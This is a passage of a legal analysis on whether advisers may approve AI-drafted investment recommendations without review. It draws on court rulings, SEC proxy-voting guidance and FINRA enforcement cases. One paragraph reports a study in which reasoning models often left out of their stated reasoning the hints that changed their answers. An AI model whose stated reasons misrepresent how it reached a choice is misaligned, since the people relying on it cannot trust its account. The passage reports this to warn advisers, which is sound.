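FINRA was stricter about the tools that professionals use. It wrote that a representative who uses one to develop a recommendation "cannot rely on the tool" to replace his own knowledge of the securities and the customer. A commentator in Financial Planning's *FINRA Vows Keen Oversight of Digital Advice Tools* doubted whether individual representatives understood their tools and expected firms' training to vary widely. FINRA asked firms whether they review recommendations that are inconsistent with the tool's output, but not whether they review recommendations that follow it. This may not have helped, because a representative has a good reason to follow the tool if his firm reviews only the recommendations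 that depart from it.

Together, the two positions have the odd result that the law may treat identical advice differently. Suppose two firms use the same well-tested tool, which gives bad advice to 20 clients in every 1,000. One firm sends the advice straight to clients. At the other, an adviser approves all 1,000 recommendations unread. Either way, the same 20 clients get the same bad advice. The automated firm may have complied throughout, because the duty requires reasonable grounds, not perfect results. The adviser may have breached his duty 1,000 times, even though his involvement left no client worse off.

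### Who makes the recommendation

One explanation is that an adviser who signs off on a recommendation is also making it and so has his own duty, while at an automated firm only the firm makes recommendations. FINRA's wording supports this because it refers to the representative who is developing a recommendation.

An adviser who approves nothing and only answers questions about how the service works, such as when the software rebalances a portfolio, makes no recommendation that could be careless. But if a client asks whether she should put her money into a particular fund and he says yes, he has made a recommendation. The duty then applies, whatever the firm calls his job.

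This explains the result well for brokers, because Reg BI binds the individual. It works less well for investment advisers, whose statute mainly addresses the firm. It also doesn't consider the effect on clients. If 1,000 people receive the same portfolios either way, a regulator might reasonably treat the adviser's breach as a technicality.

### What the client was led to expect

The other explanation is that a client who knows the firm will see only the form has a reason to make sure it is right. The SEC's staff warned robo-advisers not to imply that they consider information from outside the questionnaire, including anything the client sends separately, if they don't. Rosa told her adviser about the $80,000 by phone and had good reason to expect him to take it into account. If a robo-adviser had told her plainly that it would use only her answers, she might have looked for somewhere to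 enter the $80,000 or kept that money out of the account.

The two firms are less alike than they seemed, because clients who have an adviser tell the adviser things they would otherwise have typed into a form, and some of that information never reaches the tool. The error rate of 20 in 1,000 may hold for clients who enter their own details but be too low for clients who talk to an adviser. A firm can't assume that a tool tested in one setting will perform as well in the other.

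Clients also pay for the adviser's involvement. In July 2016, Massachusetts issued a second policy statement, which requires state-registered advisers who use another company's robo-adviser to tell clients if the automated service is available to them directly, and to explain what value the adviser adds for the fee. The Massachusetts Securities Division's *December 2016 Newsletter* (2016) gives examples of such value, such as specialised product knowledge or attention to the client's personal circumstances. State regulations also treat it as dishonest or unethical to charge a fee that is unreasonable compared with what others charge for essentially the same services. If an adviser approves everything unread, the closest comparison is the robo-adviser's fee. If the robo-adviser charges 0.25% a year and he charges 1%, Rosa would pay him $1,500 a year more on $200,000 for a review he didn't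 do.

Suppose a firm tells clients that their adviser approves the software's recommendations without reviewing each one. If the only problem were that clients expect a review, this disclosure would solve it. It might largely do so for an investment adviser, because clients can agree to a narrower service as long as the firm still has a tested process and owes them its full duty within that service, though few clients would pay extra for an approval without review. Disclosure wouldn't protect a broker's representative, because customers cannot waive Reg BI and FINRA made no exception for customers who know that the representative hasn't done the work.

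In the opposite case, a firm sends out the software's advice under the name of an adviser who never sees it. No individual has made a careless recommendation, and the tool may be excellent. The only problem is that the firm has deceived its clients about the adviser's involvement. The 2021 examiners criticised firms whose disclosures left it unclear whether a human professional was available, or whether the firm assigned one to the client. An adviser who rubber-stamps drafts usually both recommends without the necessary knowledge and lets the client believe he has it.

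A firm that doesn't want to pay for real review can lawfully remove the adviser if it tells its clients and can justify relying on the tool alone. That is easiest with the exchange-traded funds that most robo-advisers use, which clients can normally sell on any trading day. It would be much harder with Rosa's private-credit fund, because the firm would have to rely on a questionnaire to learn whether a retired client can do without her money for five years.

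## When one professional may rely on another's judgement

Even a careful adviser takes most of what he knows on trust. He doesn't audit a fund's accounts or phone the companies it lends to, and nobody expects him to. If Rosa's adviser had read all 60 drafts slowly, he would still have depended on the fund's manager, its auditor and the people who built the software. Relying on the tool is therefore not in itself a breach. The legal question is how much he must do before he may rely on it, and courts have worked on that for decades in cases about salesmen, pension trustees and company directors who relied on other people.

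### Salesmen who pass on a story

For brokers, the classic authority is *Hanly v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1969), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Five salesmen had sold shares in U.S. Sonics, a small electronics company that had lost money since it was founded in 1958 and was insolvent when they sold the shares. Much of their enthusiasm came from a business acquaintance and from an anonymous 14-page report that predicted a bright future and contained no financial statements. They told customers that the price would double or better. Sonics went bankrupt in December 1963. The SEC barred four of the men from the industry and the fifth for 60 days.

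The court upheld the bans. It held that a salesman needs an "adequate and reasonable basis" for a recommendation, and that by recommending a security he implies that he has investigated it and is acting on what he found. He may not "rely blindly upon the issuer". How much he must check varies by case, and he must check more when the shares are in a small, young company.

All five men had learned of the company's poor finances and kept quiet about them, so *Hanly* is about concealment as much as trusting too easily. An adviser who approves a sound draft without reading it has hidden nothing so damaging. But he too implies that he has investigated the investment. When Rosa receives a recommendation under her adviser's name, she can assume that he looked into it.

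An earlier Second Circuit ruling, *Walker v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1967), is closer to the case of an AI tool because the salesman had trusted his own employer. A hearing examiner had found that Walker accepted whatever literature he received and made no attempt to analyse it. The court said that he could not avoid his duty to the public "by blindly relying on his employer's brochures". A brochure promotes one product to everybody, while an AI draft starts from the client's data. This gives a representative somewhat better grounds for trusting the draft, but also makes him less likely to question it.

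Both rulings forbid blind reliance but don't say how much a person has to look at. Judges in pension cases have been more specific.

### The appraisal that nobody questioned

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs private employers' pension plans. It doesn't cover savings like Rosa's, but courts applying it have carefully considered fiduciaries who rely on experts. The best-known ruling is *Howard v. Shay* (1996), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

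Pacific Architects and Engineers, a California company, owned a large stake in Japanese property. Its employees' retirement plan bought about 40% of the company's shares from the president, Edward Shay, in 1974 and sold them back to him in 1988. The two fiduciaries who arranged the 1988 sale worked for Shay. They hired the accounting firm Arthur Young to value the shares and agreed to accept its price before seeing it.

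Arthur Young found that Pacific had net assets of more than $83 a share, then applied three discounts that brought the price to $14.40. It took 60% off the value of the Japanese joint venture, 40 to 50% because the plan held only a minority of the shares, and 50% because the shares were hard to sell. Six months earlier it had taken only 40% off the joint venture, and it didn't explain the change. It also used the volatility of Japanese property to justify all three discounts. The fiduciaries asked about none of this and had agreed to sell by the day after the report arrived.

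The court held that a fiduciary who relies on an expert must investigate the expert's qualifications, give the expert complete and accurate information, and make certain that relying on the advice is reasonably justified under the circumstances. The fiduciary doesn't have to become an appraiser, but must make an honest effort to read and understand the valuation and question whatever doesn't make sense. If doubts remain after talking to the expert, the fiduciary should have a second firm review the work.

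Judge O'Scannlain dissented. He thought the majority had invented the requirement of justified reliance, and that fiduciaries who have chosen an expert carefully and informed him fully should be able to accept his conclusions. He argued that people hire experts because they can't do the work themselves. That argument could also apply to an adviser whose AI tool analyses portfolios better than he can.

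Other courts sided with the majority. The judges in a 2002 appeal, *Chao v. Hall Holding*, applied all three conditions, according to a summary by BenefitsLink, an employee-benefits website. Proskauer's *Trustees Beware, as Seventh Circuit Gives No Deference to Reliance on Experts* describes a 2006 ruling in which another appeals court seemed to give a trustee no credit for having used a valuation firm.

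These cases all concern sales of an employer's shares to or from its own workers' plan, where whoever picks the expert may gain from the price. Haynes Boone's *Fifth Circuit Addresses ERISA Fiduciary Duty* describes a later case in which the former owner had himself influenced the appraiser's result. The Ninth Circuit addressed its instructions on reading and questioning an expert's valuation to a "conflicted fiduciary", so a court might ask less of an adviser with nothing to gain. A broker who earns a commission on the private-credit fund would struggle to claim that he had nothing to gain.

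### The pension test applied to software

The condition that the expert be qualified is the hardest to apply to AI. Even human experts have to be judged on whether they suit the job. Pacific had dropped its previous appraiser on advice that it needed one who could value Japanese real estate. But a person's ability at one task is a fair guide to their ability at another. Someone who has passed a demanding exam in portfolio management can almost certainly read a client's file, whereas a model may do very well on the exam and still misread the file.

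A model has no professional qualifications, and the closest substitute is a record of its errors on similar clients and products. If a firm has tested a tool only on portfolios of exchange-traded funds, it has no record of how the tool handles products that lock up a client's money for five years. The record also applies only to the version tested, and a vendor can replace a model overnight, whereas an appraiser remains the same person. The adviser can't run these tests himself, but his firm can, and he may reasonably rely on the results if he knows what the firm tested.

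The condition about information fits an AI tool much better, and Rosa's adviser fails it. He would lose even if Judge O'Scannlain decided the case, because the judge accepted that fiduciaries must make sure an expert's information is complete and up to date. The judge discussed an older case in which a company's directors relied on a valuation 13 and 20 months after the appraiser made it, although they knew the company had missed the growth forecasts behind it. Rosa's adviser also knew something that made the file out of date. In *Hall Holding*, nobody told the appraiser that a retirement plan would use his valuation to buy stock, and the plan then bought stock in a different company from the one he had valued.

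An appraiser who lacks an important fact will usually ask for it, but software works with what it receives unless its designers have built in a check for missing facts. The adviser may also not know which parts of the file the tool reads, so he can't be sure he has given it everything it needs. A firm could largely solve this by listing on each draft the client facts the tool used and any that were left blank.

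To justify relying on a document, the adviser must read and question it, which Pacific's fiduciaries did not do. He can compare a draft with the fund's own papers in a few minutes. A second opinion also costs much less than it did in 1988, because he can put the same case to another model. But models trained on similar material tend to share mistakes, and a second model would not find any planned withdrawals in Rosa's file either. An adviser who approves every draft has in effect accepted them all before reading any, which closely resembles the worst fault in *Howard*, agreeing to the price before seeing it.

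Pacific's fiduciaries made one decision worth millions, whereas the adviser makes 60 decisions in a morning. ERISA measures prudence "under the circumstances then prevailing", and Reg BI requires reasonable diligence, so a court would probably not expect the adviser to examine a draft that moves $500 between two index funds as closely as Pacific's fiduciaries had to examine their decision. A draft that ties up a retired client's $200,000 for five years deserves much closer review than the $500 move.

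### Trustees who delegate and directors who rely

Trust law offers more support for the firm's position. Under the older rule, a trustee could not delegate work that he could reasonably do himself. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law that most states have adopted, lets trustees delegate investment decisions if they use reasonable care in choosing the agent, setting the terms and periodically reviewing the agent's work. A trustee who takes this care isn't liable for the agent's decisions and doesn't have to review each trade.

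A firm that chooses a tool carefully, limits what it may recommend and tests it every quarter has done much the same. But under the Act, the agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care, so beneficiaries who can no longer sue the trustee can sue the agent instead. Software has no legal duty to Rosa, and the vendor's contract is normally with the firm. An adviser who signs a draft also presents the decision as his own, whereas a trustee who delegates is open about handing it to someone else. Nor does delegation protect a trustee from liability for faults he knows about. In *Mosser v. Darrow* (1951), the Supreme Court held a bankruptcy trustee liable for breaches that he knew his agents had committed. An adviser who has noticed that the tool ignores planned withdrawals can't keep relying on it for retired clients.

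Company directors get the most generous treatment. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, which governs most large American companies, fully protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert, provided that the expert was chosen with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute about the Walt Disney Company's severance payment to its president, the Delaware Supreme Court said shareholders can defeat this defence by showing, for instance, that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, or that the problem was so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the court had refused to protect directors who approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute oral presentation, with no valuation in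 front of them.

The Delaware statute covers reports by officers, employees and other persons, so a tool's output probably counts only when a person presents it. More importantly, directors are liable for gross negligence, while investment advisers are liable for simple negligence. In *Howard* the Ninth Circuit criticised the trial judge for applying the business judgment rule, which shields directors' honest decisions, because that rule belongs to corporate law. An adviser can't expect the leniency courts show directors, and even a director would have trouble defending approval of a document he hadn't read.

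### Voting clients' shares on someone else's advice

Unlike these people, investment advisers who vote their clients' shares have a queue of decisions to get through, and regulators have argued about this for more than twenty years.

Public companies ask shareholders to vote on directors, mergers, executive pay and other matters. Most investors vote by proxy, and an investment adviser who manages a client's portfolio often votes for the client. A large adviser may vote at thousands of company meetings a year. Proxy advisory firms, chiefly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, analyse the proposals, recommend votes and run the platforms on which advisers cast them. The platform can fill in the ballot according to the recommendations and submit it unless someone at the adviser changes the votes, a practice critics call robo-voting.

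The SEC's 2003 proxy voting rule, Rule 206(4)-6, requires investment advisers who vote clients' shares to adopt written policies reasonably designed to ensure that they vote in the clients' best interest. Advisers must also describe those policies to clients and tell them how to find out how the adviser voted. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a speech he gave as director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, Daly (2026) recalls that the agency never required advisers to vote every share. In 2003 it accepted that abstaining may serve a client better when voting costs more than it is worth. But in 2004 SEC staff wrote letters, since withdrawn, indicating that advisers could deal with their own conflicts of interest by outsourcing votes to a proxy firm. Daly concedes that the agency may have led advisers to treat these firms as a "de facto regulatory safe harbor".

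In its *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019), the SEC tried to restore advisers' own judgement to proxy voting. Under the guidance, an adviser with voting authority should investigate enough to avoid voting on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. If it uses a proxy firm, it could sample the filled-in ballots before they go out, consider new information and analyse contested matters more closely. The adviser should also consider whether the firm has the capacity and competency to analyse the proposals, which may depend partly on the quality of its staff and "technology". The SEC therefore already treats an expert's systems as part of its qualifications, which gives some support for judging an AI tool by its test results.

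The sampling passage is the most useful precedent for firms that want to review AI drafts selectively. The SEC accepted that an adviser can meet its duty without checking every ballot, as long as it gives closer review to those that could matter. A firm could similarly sample drafts for small rebalancing trades and read those recommending illiquid products in full.

That arrangement might suit an investment advisory firm, whose duties on votes and on advice come from the same statute. It doesn't suit a broker's representative, because Reg BI requires a reasonable basis for each recommendation to each customer, and a sample gives him no knowledge of the customers outside it. The SEC also tells advisers to consider a vote's potential effect on the value of the client's investments when deciding how closely to review it. One fund's vote on whether to keep an auditor rarely affects any client's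 wealth, but Rosa's draft could, so by that measure it needs as close a review as a contested merger.

### What agreement with a proxy adviser measures

*Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (Iliev and Lowry, 2015) found that more than a quarter of US mutual funds relied almost entirely on the recommendations of ISS, a proxy advisory firm. *The Realities of Robo-Voting* (Doyle, 2018), published by a business-friendly think tank, counted 175 asset managers that had voted with ISS 95% of the time.

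The 95% agreement rate may be weak evidence that an adviser merely copies its proxy firm. Suppose an adviser votes on 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are routine matters on which nearly all investors and proxy firms agree. It studies the other 100 and departs from the proxy firm on half of them. Its agreement rate is 95%, only five points below that of an adviser that copies every recommendation. On the contested proposals alone, the rates are 50% and 100%. Daly rightly focuses on "non-routine matters" when he asks whether clients should be concerned about an adviser whose record on them is nearly identical to a proxy firm's standard positions.

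Even full agreement on contested votes has innocent explanations. An adviser may have picked the proxy firm because it shares the firm's views. ISS also consults investors when it writes its policies, so investors have some influence on them. Many advisers give the proxy firm custom guidelines, in which case the firm fills in the ballot according to the adviser's own policy.

Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, separated ISS's influence on investors from their independent agreement with it. ISS first screened companies by their one- and three-year shareholder returns relative to the median for their industry group, then examined executives' pay more closely at those below a cut-off. Companies just above and just below the cut-off were similar, but those below were more likely to receive a negative recommendation, which lowered support in votes on pay by about 25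 percentage points. Many investors were therefore evidently following ISS's advice rather than reaching the same view by themselves. But the study doesn't show whether those investors read ISS's report and found it convincing or never opened it. None of these studies measures whether the votes were good for clients.

The figures are also getting old. Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs (2026) write in *2026 Proxy Season Trends* that for years companies could predict votes with some confidence from proxy firms' standard policies and the habits of the largest index managers, but that this changed in the 2026 season. They work for a firm that helps companies win such votes, so they have reason to follow them closely, and perhaps also to stress their unpredictability.

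### Where the SEC stood by December 2026

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisory firms, accusing the firms of pushing political agendas. In his speech on January 8, 2026, Daly said that many advisers use a proxy firm's recommendations as their default vote, and that everyone knows how much effort it takes to override a default. He asked whether an adviser who routinely follows standard recommendations, without tailored instructions or independent analysis, has made a reasonable inquiry into the client's objectives, and answered "Maybe". He was speaking for himself, not the Commission.

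He then recommended AI, describing an agent that could read hundreds of proxy statements, assess them against the adviser's own values and draft a large number of votes almost for free. He said the adviser would have to train such agents and review their output, and that AI done right "enhances—not replaces—human judgment". According to ESG Dive, JPMorgan Chase's asset and wealth management arm had announced the day before that it would use AI instead of outside proxy advisers.

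An adviser who can't bring himself to override ISS's default seems unlikely to override a machine's. An agent that follows the adviser's own values would keep a stranger's politics out of the votes, but it wouldn't make him more attentive. If he sends out the agent's drafts unread, nobody has judged the individual votes, and the only human judgement is in the instructions the agent received beforehand. Daly's condition that someone review the output therefore matters a great deal, but he didn't say how much review he meant.

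In July, Daly repeated his call for advisers to rethink their voting, as Dechert's *SEC's Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026) reports. At the start of December, the Commission issued its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. It confirms that an adviser and a client with a passive strategy, such as tracking an index, can agree that the adviser won't vote at all or will only abstain, provided the client gives informed consent after full and fair disclosure. An adviser that does vote must still investigate first. Two days after announcing the change, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that advisers remain responsible for their votes even when they use proxy firms, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026).

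The supplement also allows methods that need no judgement about the individual vote. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) describes mirror voting, in which the adviser splits a fund's votes in the same proportions as other shareholders' votes, and pass-through voting, in which the fund's investors state their own preferences. Clients seem willing to accept some mechanical rules. In Vanguard's programme, which lets fund investors choose a voting policy, 38% of selections by assets went to a policy aligned with company boards, though only 1% went to mirror voting.

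This is the best support in the proxy rules for approval without judgement. The SEC lets an adviser stop exercising judgement if the client knows and agrees, much as it lets a robo-adviser work without a reviewer. That permission doesn't cover an adviser who claims to exercise judgement while copying someone else's. The SEC also limits the supplement to voting and says that it isn't a general interpretation of the fiduciary duty, so a firm can't simply apply it to investment recommendations.

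### Four tools, from a calculator to a language model

An adviser who uses a calculator to work out a bond's yield doesn't need to understand its code, because the calculation has one right answer that he can check on another machine. He is still responsible for the numbers he enters and how he interprets the result. If he enters a 9% annual return into a retirement calculator, the arithmetic will be correct, but the client may still run out of money. Choosing a fund for Rosa is different because no second machine can confirm that the choice is right for her.

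An adviser can reasonably assume that colleagues have examined the fees, legal structure and management of any fund on the firm's approved product list, and he can concentrate on the funds they kept. But the list contains no information about the client, and the SEC's staff and the court in *Walker* both refused to let such material from the employer replace the adviser's own understanding.

A vendor's opaque model raises the difficulty that divided the judges in *Howard*. Suppose the model ranks funds for each client without giving reasons because the vendor treats its method as a trade secret. Arthur Young didn't explain its 50% discount either, but the fiduciaries could have asked it to, whereas nobody at the adviser's firm can explain the ranking. The adviser may still use the ranking to find candidates, as long as he has his own grounds for the one he picks. Under the majority's test,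 he can't offer the ranking itself as his reason. Under Judge O'Scannlain's, he might be able to if the firm had chosen the model with care and measured its results on many similar clients, but he would still have to make sure that the model had the right facts.

When a language model gives reasons for a recommendation, its output looks most like an appraiser's report, because the adviser can read the reasons and dispute them. They are useful mainly because they show what the recommendation assumes. If Rosa's draft says that the fund suits her because she has no planned withdrawals, an adviser who remembers the phone call will notice the mistake. An opaque ranking would not show that assumption.

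The reasons a model gives are weaker evidence of how it made its choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and the questions weren't about investments. Still, an adviser can't tell from a draft's persuasive argument whether that argument produced the recommendation, so he should check its claims against the fund's documents and the client's circumstances.

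He can also question the model, which he could not do with a brochure and which Pacific's fiduciaries did not bother to do. He could ask whether the advice would change if Rosa needed $80,000 next year. That would supply the fact missing from the file, and a competent model should then withdraw the recommendation or reduce the amount. This would take about a minute, but he has to remember the call to ask.

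## Enforcement cases: people who signed blind and models nobody checked

Few disputes about investment advice reach a court, so rulings on reliance show only part of how the rules are enforced. Most cases end in a settlement with the SEC or FINRA, and what those agencies choose to punish matters at least as much to someone like Rosa's adviser. Their cases include people who approved investments without examining them and firms that relied on a model nobody had properly checked.

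### Western International Securities and the L Bonds

The case closest to an adviser approving recommendations without real review is *SEC v. Western International Securities*, the SEC's first lawsuit over Reg BI's care obligation. In June 2022, the SEC charged Western, a broker-dealer, and five of its representatives (SEC, 2022). Between July 2020 and April 2021, the firm's representatives sold $13.3 million of high-risk corporate bonds, called L Bonds, to retirees and other retail investors. The five charged representatives sold only about $2.1 million of that total.

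GWG Holdings, which issued the bonds, bought life insurance policies from people who no longer wanted them, paid the premiums and collected when the insured person died. In 2018 and 2019 it combined with Beneficient, a loss-making company that lent money to owners of hard-to-sell assets, and then stopped buying policies. The L Bonds paid 5.5% to 8.5% a year for terms of two to seven years. They had no credit rating and no market where buyers could resell them. GWG warned on the second page of its prospectus that the bonds suited only people "with substantial financial resources and with no need for liquidity". GWG filed for bankruptcy in April 2022.

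In its complaint, the SEC (2022) alleged that the five brokers did not understand the GWG bonds they were selling. Two believed GWG was still investing in life insurance. Three wrongly thought the insurance policies themselves secured the bonds. One assumed Beneficient was profitable and admitted he had not looked at its accounts. Western required a training course, but four of the five had taken it for an earlier issue of the bonds, and the firm did not make them repeat it after GWG changed its business.

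Before Western approved the 2020 bonds for sale, its chief compliance officer had read GWG's annual report and a detailed due-diligence report by an outside party. The officer did not share the due-diligence report with the representatives, their supervisors or the rest of the compliance staff.

One buyer, a 79-year-old retired truck driver with an income of $35,000 a year, invested $100,000, a third of his liquid wealth. His broker's written reason was that the customer wanted more interest than the 0.05% he earned at the bank. That reason would have justified almost any bond, and an AI tool might write much the same about Rosa's deposits. Another customer, a 66-year-old retiree, resembles Rosa even more closely. She had told her broker she wanted no risk to the capital that provided her retirement income, and he sold her $55,000 of seven-year L Bonds.

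A supervisor, or the supervisor's delegate, signed the paperwork for these purchases. According to the SEC, they checked only that the forms were complete and that the bonds did not exceed 10% of the customer's net worth. The compliance department then checked for missing documents and signatures, and for an explanation if the purchase exceeded the limit, but did not consider whether the bonds were in the customer's best interest. The truck driver's purchase came to 10% of his net worth, so it passed.

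The limit was also easy to get around. One customer wanted more bonds than his reported net worth of $250,000 allowed, and his broker told him so. The customer then said he had $800,000 in gold. The broker did nothing to confirm it, and nobody else at the firm questioned it. The broker also wrote that the customer was using a "small portion" of his retirement account, when the bonds made up half of it.

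The SEC (2024) announced a settlement with all six defendants on July 31, 2024. Western agreed to give up $34,468 in commissions and fees and pay interest and a $160,000 penalty. The total was $196,468.63, or about 1.5% of the value of the bonds sold. Each broker agreed to pay a $12,500 penalty and give up the commissions. According to the law firm Stradley Ronon's note *As Regulation Best Interest Enforcement Cases Accelerate, It’s Time to Shift Strategy* (2024), those commissions were between $5,808 and $31,699 per broker, including interest. All six defendants also accepted court orders not to violate Reg BI again.

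### What the SEC's theory means for a signature

The SEC charged the brokers even though they seem to have done what Western required and their supervisors had approved the sales. Another law firm's analysis, Perkins Coie's *SEC's First Reg BI Lawsuit Takes Strong Position on Individual Liability* (2022), concludes that each representative has a personal duty that cannot be delegated, and that neither following the firm's procedures nor getting a supervisor's approval is enough to meet it. If that is right, an adviser cannot defend approving an unread draft by saying his firm approved the tool and told him to use it.

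The due-diligence report is especially relevant to the argument that a firm can understand a recommendation on the adviser's behalf. Western's compliance officer had studied the bonds, so on that argument Western could have said that it had used reasonable diligence to understand them. The SEC still charged both the firm and the brokers with failing to understand the bonds' risks. On the SEC's theory, knowledge held by someone who plays no part in the recommendation does little good. A firm's testing team may know that an AI tool handles lock-ups badly, but that won't help Rosa unless someone tells her adviser or blocks such drafts.

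The case doesn't settle what happens when the advice is good, because the SEC chose brokers who had misunderstood the product and also sold it to people it didn't suit. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Files First Enforcement Action Alleging Violations* (2022) notes that a regulator might have brought a similar case under the older suitability rule, so the SEC was not stretching the new one. The brokers had also picked the bonds themselves and kept most of a commission of 3.25% to 5%. An adviser who earns a flat yearly fee and approves an AI's choice looks less blameworthy, although he also doesn't understand what he is recommending.

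The SEC did not sue the supervisors or the compliance officer. It used their approvals, given without real review, as evidence that the firm's procedures were inadequate. *Western* is therefore mainly about people who recommend an investment and offers less guidance on people who only countersign.

### Why the settlement binds nobody else

The case against Western International Securities set no precedent on whether a broker must personally understand a recommendation, because the judge gave no opinion on that question. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Western International Securities, Inc*, signed on August 28, 2024, records that Western neither admitted nor denied the allegations and waived findings of fact and conclusions of law. The judge ordered the firm to obey Reg BI and pay the agreed sum. A broker in a later case is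 therefore free to argue that he need not personally understand what he recommends. No court has tested the SEC's detailed account of what happened at Western.

Settlements still affect behaviour, because firms' lawyers read them as a guide to what the SEC will pursue. A court ruling may also have become more likely. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people the SEC accuses of securities fraud are entitled to a jury trial when it seeks fines. The law firm Stradley Ronon expects the decision to push Reg BI cases into federal court as well. But a court will rule only if someone refuses to settle, and a broker facing a $12,500 penalty has little reason to pay for a trial.

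### Supervisors who approved without assessing

FINRA has dealt more directly with people who countersign. Its rules require firms to supervise their representatives, and a registered supervisor, called a principal, often must approve a sale before it goes through.

In a settlement reported by FINRA (2025), a supervisor at IBN Financial Services, a firm in New York State, had approved sales of investments that are hard to sell, such as property funds not traded on an exchange. The first customer was 71, retired and had a net worth of about $852,000, excluding the home. The supervisor approved all five of the investments a representative recommended, totalling $400,000, which put 47% of the customer's wealth into speculative products. The second customer earned no more than $25,000 a year, and the supervisor approved 11 sales that put 77% of that customer's wealth into such products. FINRA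 found that the supervisor and the firm took no further step before approving the sales, although the firm's procedures required them to evaluate whether there was good cause for such concentrations.

All the warning signs were in the application documents. The supervisor needed no special knowledge of the products to see that a retired person was about to put nearly half of their savings into investments they could not easily sell. The supervisor was fined $5,000, suspended from supervisory roles for a month and ordered to take 20 hours of training on Reg BI. The firm paid $50,000.

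FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions March 2026* (2026) describes a similar case, in which customers, including seniors, put $443,000 into speculative bonds. Their representatives' supervisor reviewed the application documents and approved every sale. FINRA objected that he had not reasonably assessed whether the bonds fitted the customers' profiles, given how much of their money was going into them. People usually object to rubber-stamping for the same reason, which is that the reviewer makes no proper judgement about the paperwork.

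A third case involved proposals that contained errors. Fifth Third Securities, a bank-owned broker, sold variable annuities, which are insurance contracts whose value depends on investments. Its representatives often proposed exchanging one annuity for another, and ThinkAdvisor (2018), a news site for advisers, reports that some proposals left out a valuable benefit the customer would lose or listed one that the new contract did not include. Principals approved about 92% of the applications. FINRA found that the firm had no reasonable basis for many of those approvals, and Fifth Third agreed to pay a $4 million fine and about $2 million to customers.

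The annuity case is a close match for AI drafts, because language models also state false things fluently. Under FINRA's rule on these products, a principal must determine that an application has a reasonable basis before approving it, so principals have to reach their own conclusion. No such rule exists for AI drafts in general. We can't conclude much from the 92% figure without knowing how many of the applications were sound, and FINRA based its finding on the firm's weak supervision.

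These supervisors' job was to check recommendations that someone else had made. An adviser who approves an AI draft does something similar, but the law also treats the recommendation as his own, so it would be odd to hold him to a lower standard than his supervisor. Firms could answer that supervisors have an explicit duty to review, which makes the failure easy to prove. They could add that an adviser who already knows the fund and the client may have a reasonable basis for the recommendation without a long review, though that doesn't help an adviser who knows neither.

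### Warnings that nobody acted on

Some reviewers notice a problem and do too little about it. FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Christopher Cacace* (2025) is one of the few contested cases of this kind. Cacace was chief compliance officer at SW Financial, a Long Island brokerage, from May 2017 to November 2019. During that time, four representatives traded excessively in customers' accounts. Monthly reports from the company that processed the firm's trades flagged 14 of those accounts 66 times. FINRA's enforcement staff alleged that Cacace typically responded by sending some customers a letter asking them to confirm they knew their accounts were actively traded.

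Cacace argued that he was not the brokers' supervisor and had no power to stop them. FINRA's hearing panel decided that he shared responsibility for supervising them and had to take reasonable steps to see that somebody acted on the warnings. The panel said he could have gone to the regulators or resigned when the owners would not act. It fined him $5,000, suspended him from supervisory roles for 30 business days and required him to requalify. An adviser whose employer expects 60 approvals in a morning might also claim to be powerless. The decision applies FINRA's supervision rule rather than Reg BI, but it suggests that pressure from an employer would be a weak excuse.

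The same thing happened at Western. In a separate order from July 30, 2024, the SEC (2024) found that one of the firm's representatives had day-traded options in 19 customer accounts, which paid about $1.27 million in commissions in roughly a year. Western's compliance chief raised concerns in March 2021, and the firm sent letters to six customers. No customer returned a signed letter within 30 days. The firm's procedures then required it to restrict trading in the accounts, but it did not. A supervisor also failed several times to apply a policy requiring advance approval of large options trades.

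The firm's compliance chief responded in part by asking some customers to update their forms to show a higher risk tolerance, in line with the trading. This made the problem worse, because the representative then arranged for them to sign forms containing false information. Western paid a $140,000 penalty, which took account of its cooperation with the investigation, and had already paid customers $9 million. Anyone reviewing AI drafts could take a similar shortcut. If the software flags a conflict between a recommendation and the client's profile, editing the profile may be the quickest way to clear the flag.

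Penalties are much harsher when a firm's leaders do the trading themselves. FINRA expelled the brokerage Reid & Rudiger and barred its cofounders over a strategy that was almost certain to lose customers money, according to Traders Union's *FINRA expels Reid & Rudiger, bars cofounders over excessive trading violations*. One account would have needed to gain more than 111% a year just to cover its costs. FINRA treated the trading as both fraud and a breach of Reg BI's care obligation. It suspended two supervisors from supervisory roles for three months.

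### A false mark of review

A FINRA decision (2024) points to a different way of charging someone who approves without looking. A supervisor named Centeno was supposed to review exception reports on unusual transactions. He let them pile up for weeks or months, then marked batches of old reports as reviewed. He often spent a few seconds on a report that contained hundreds or thousands of transactions. He was charged with falsifying the firm's records, in breach of a rule that requires high standards of commercial honour. FINRA's hearing panel said that his failure to do the job was only background to that charge.

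The distinction matters for AI drafts because it avoids the dispute over who has to understand a recommendation. If the button in the approval queue says "I have reviewed this recommendation", an adviser who presses it without reading the draft makes a false entry in the firm's records, even if the advice is excellent. If the button only says "approve" or "send", that charge is harder to make. Firms may prefer the vaguer wording for that reason, but it would also give them less to show an examiner.

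Centeno's case also shows when speed is good evidence that a reviewer didn't read what they approved. Nobody can read thousands of transactions in a few seconds, but approving a one-page draft in 90 seconds proves little by itself.

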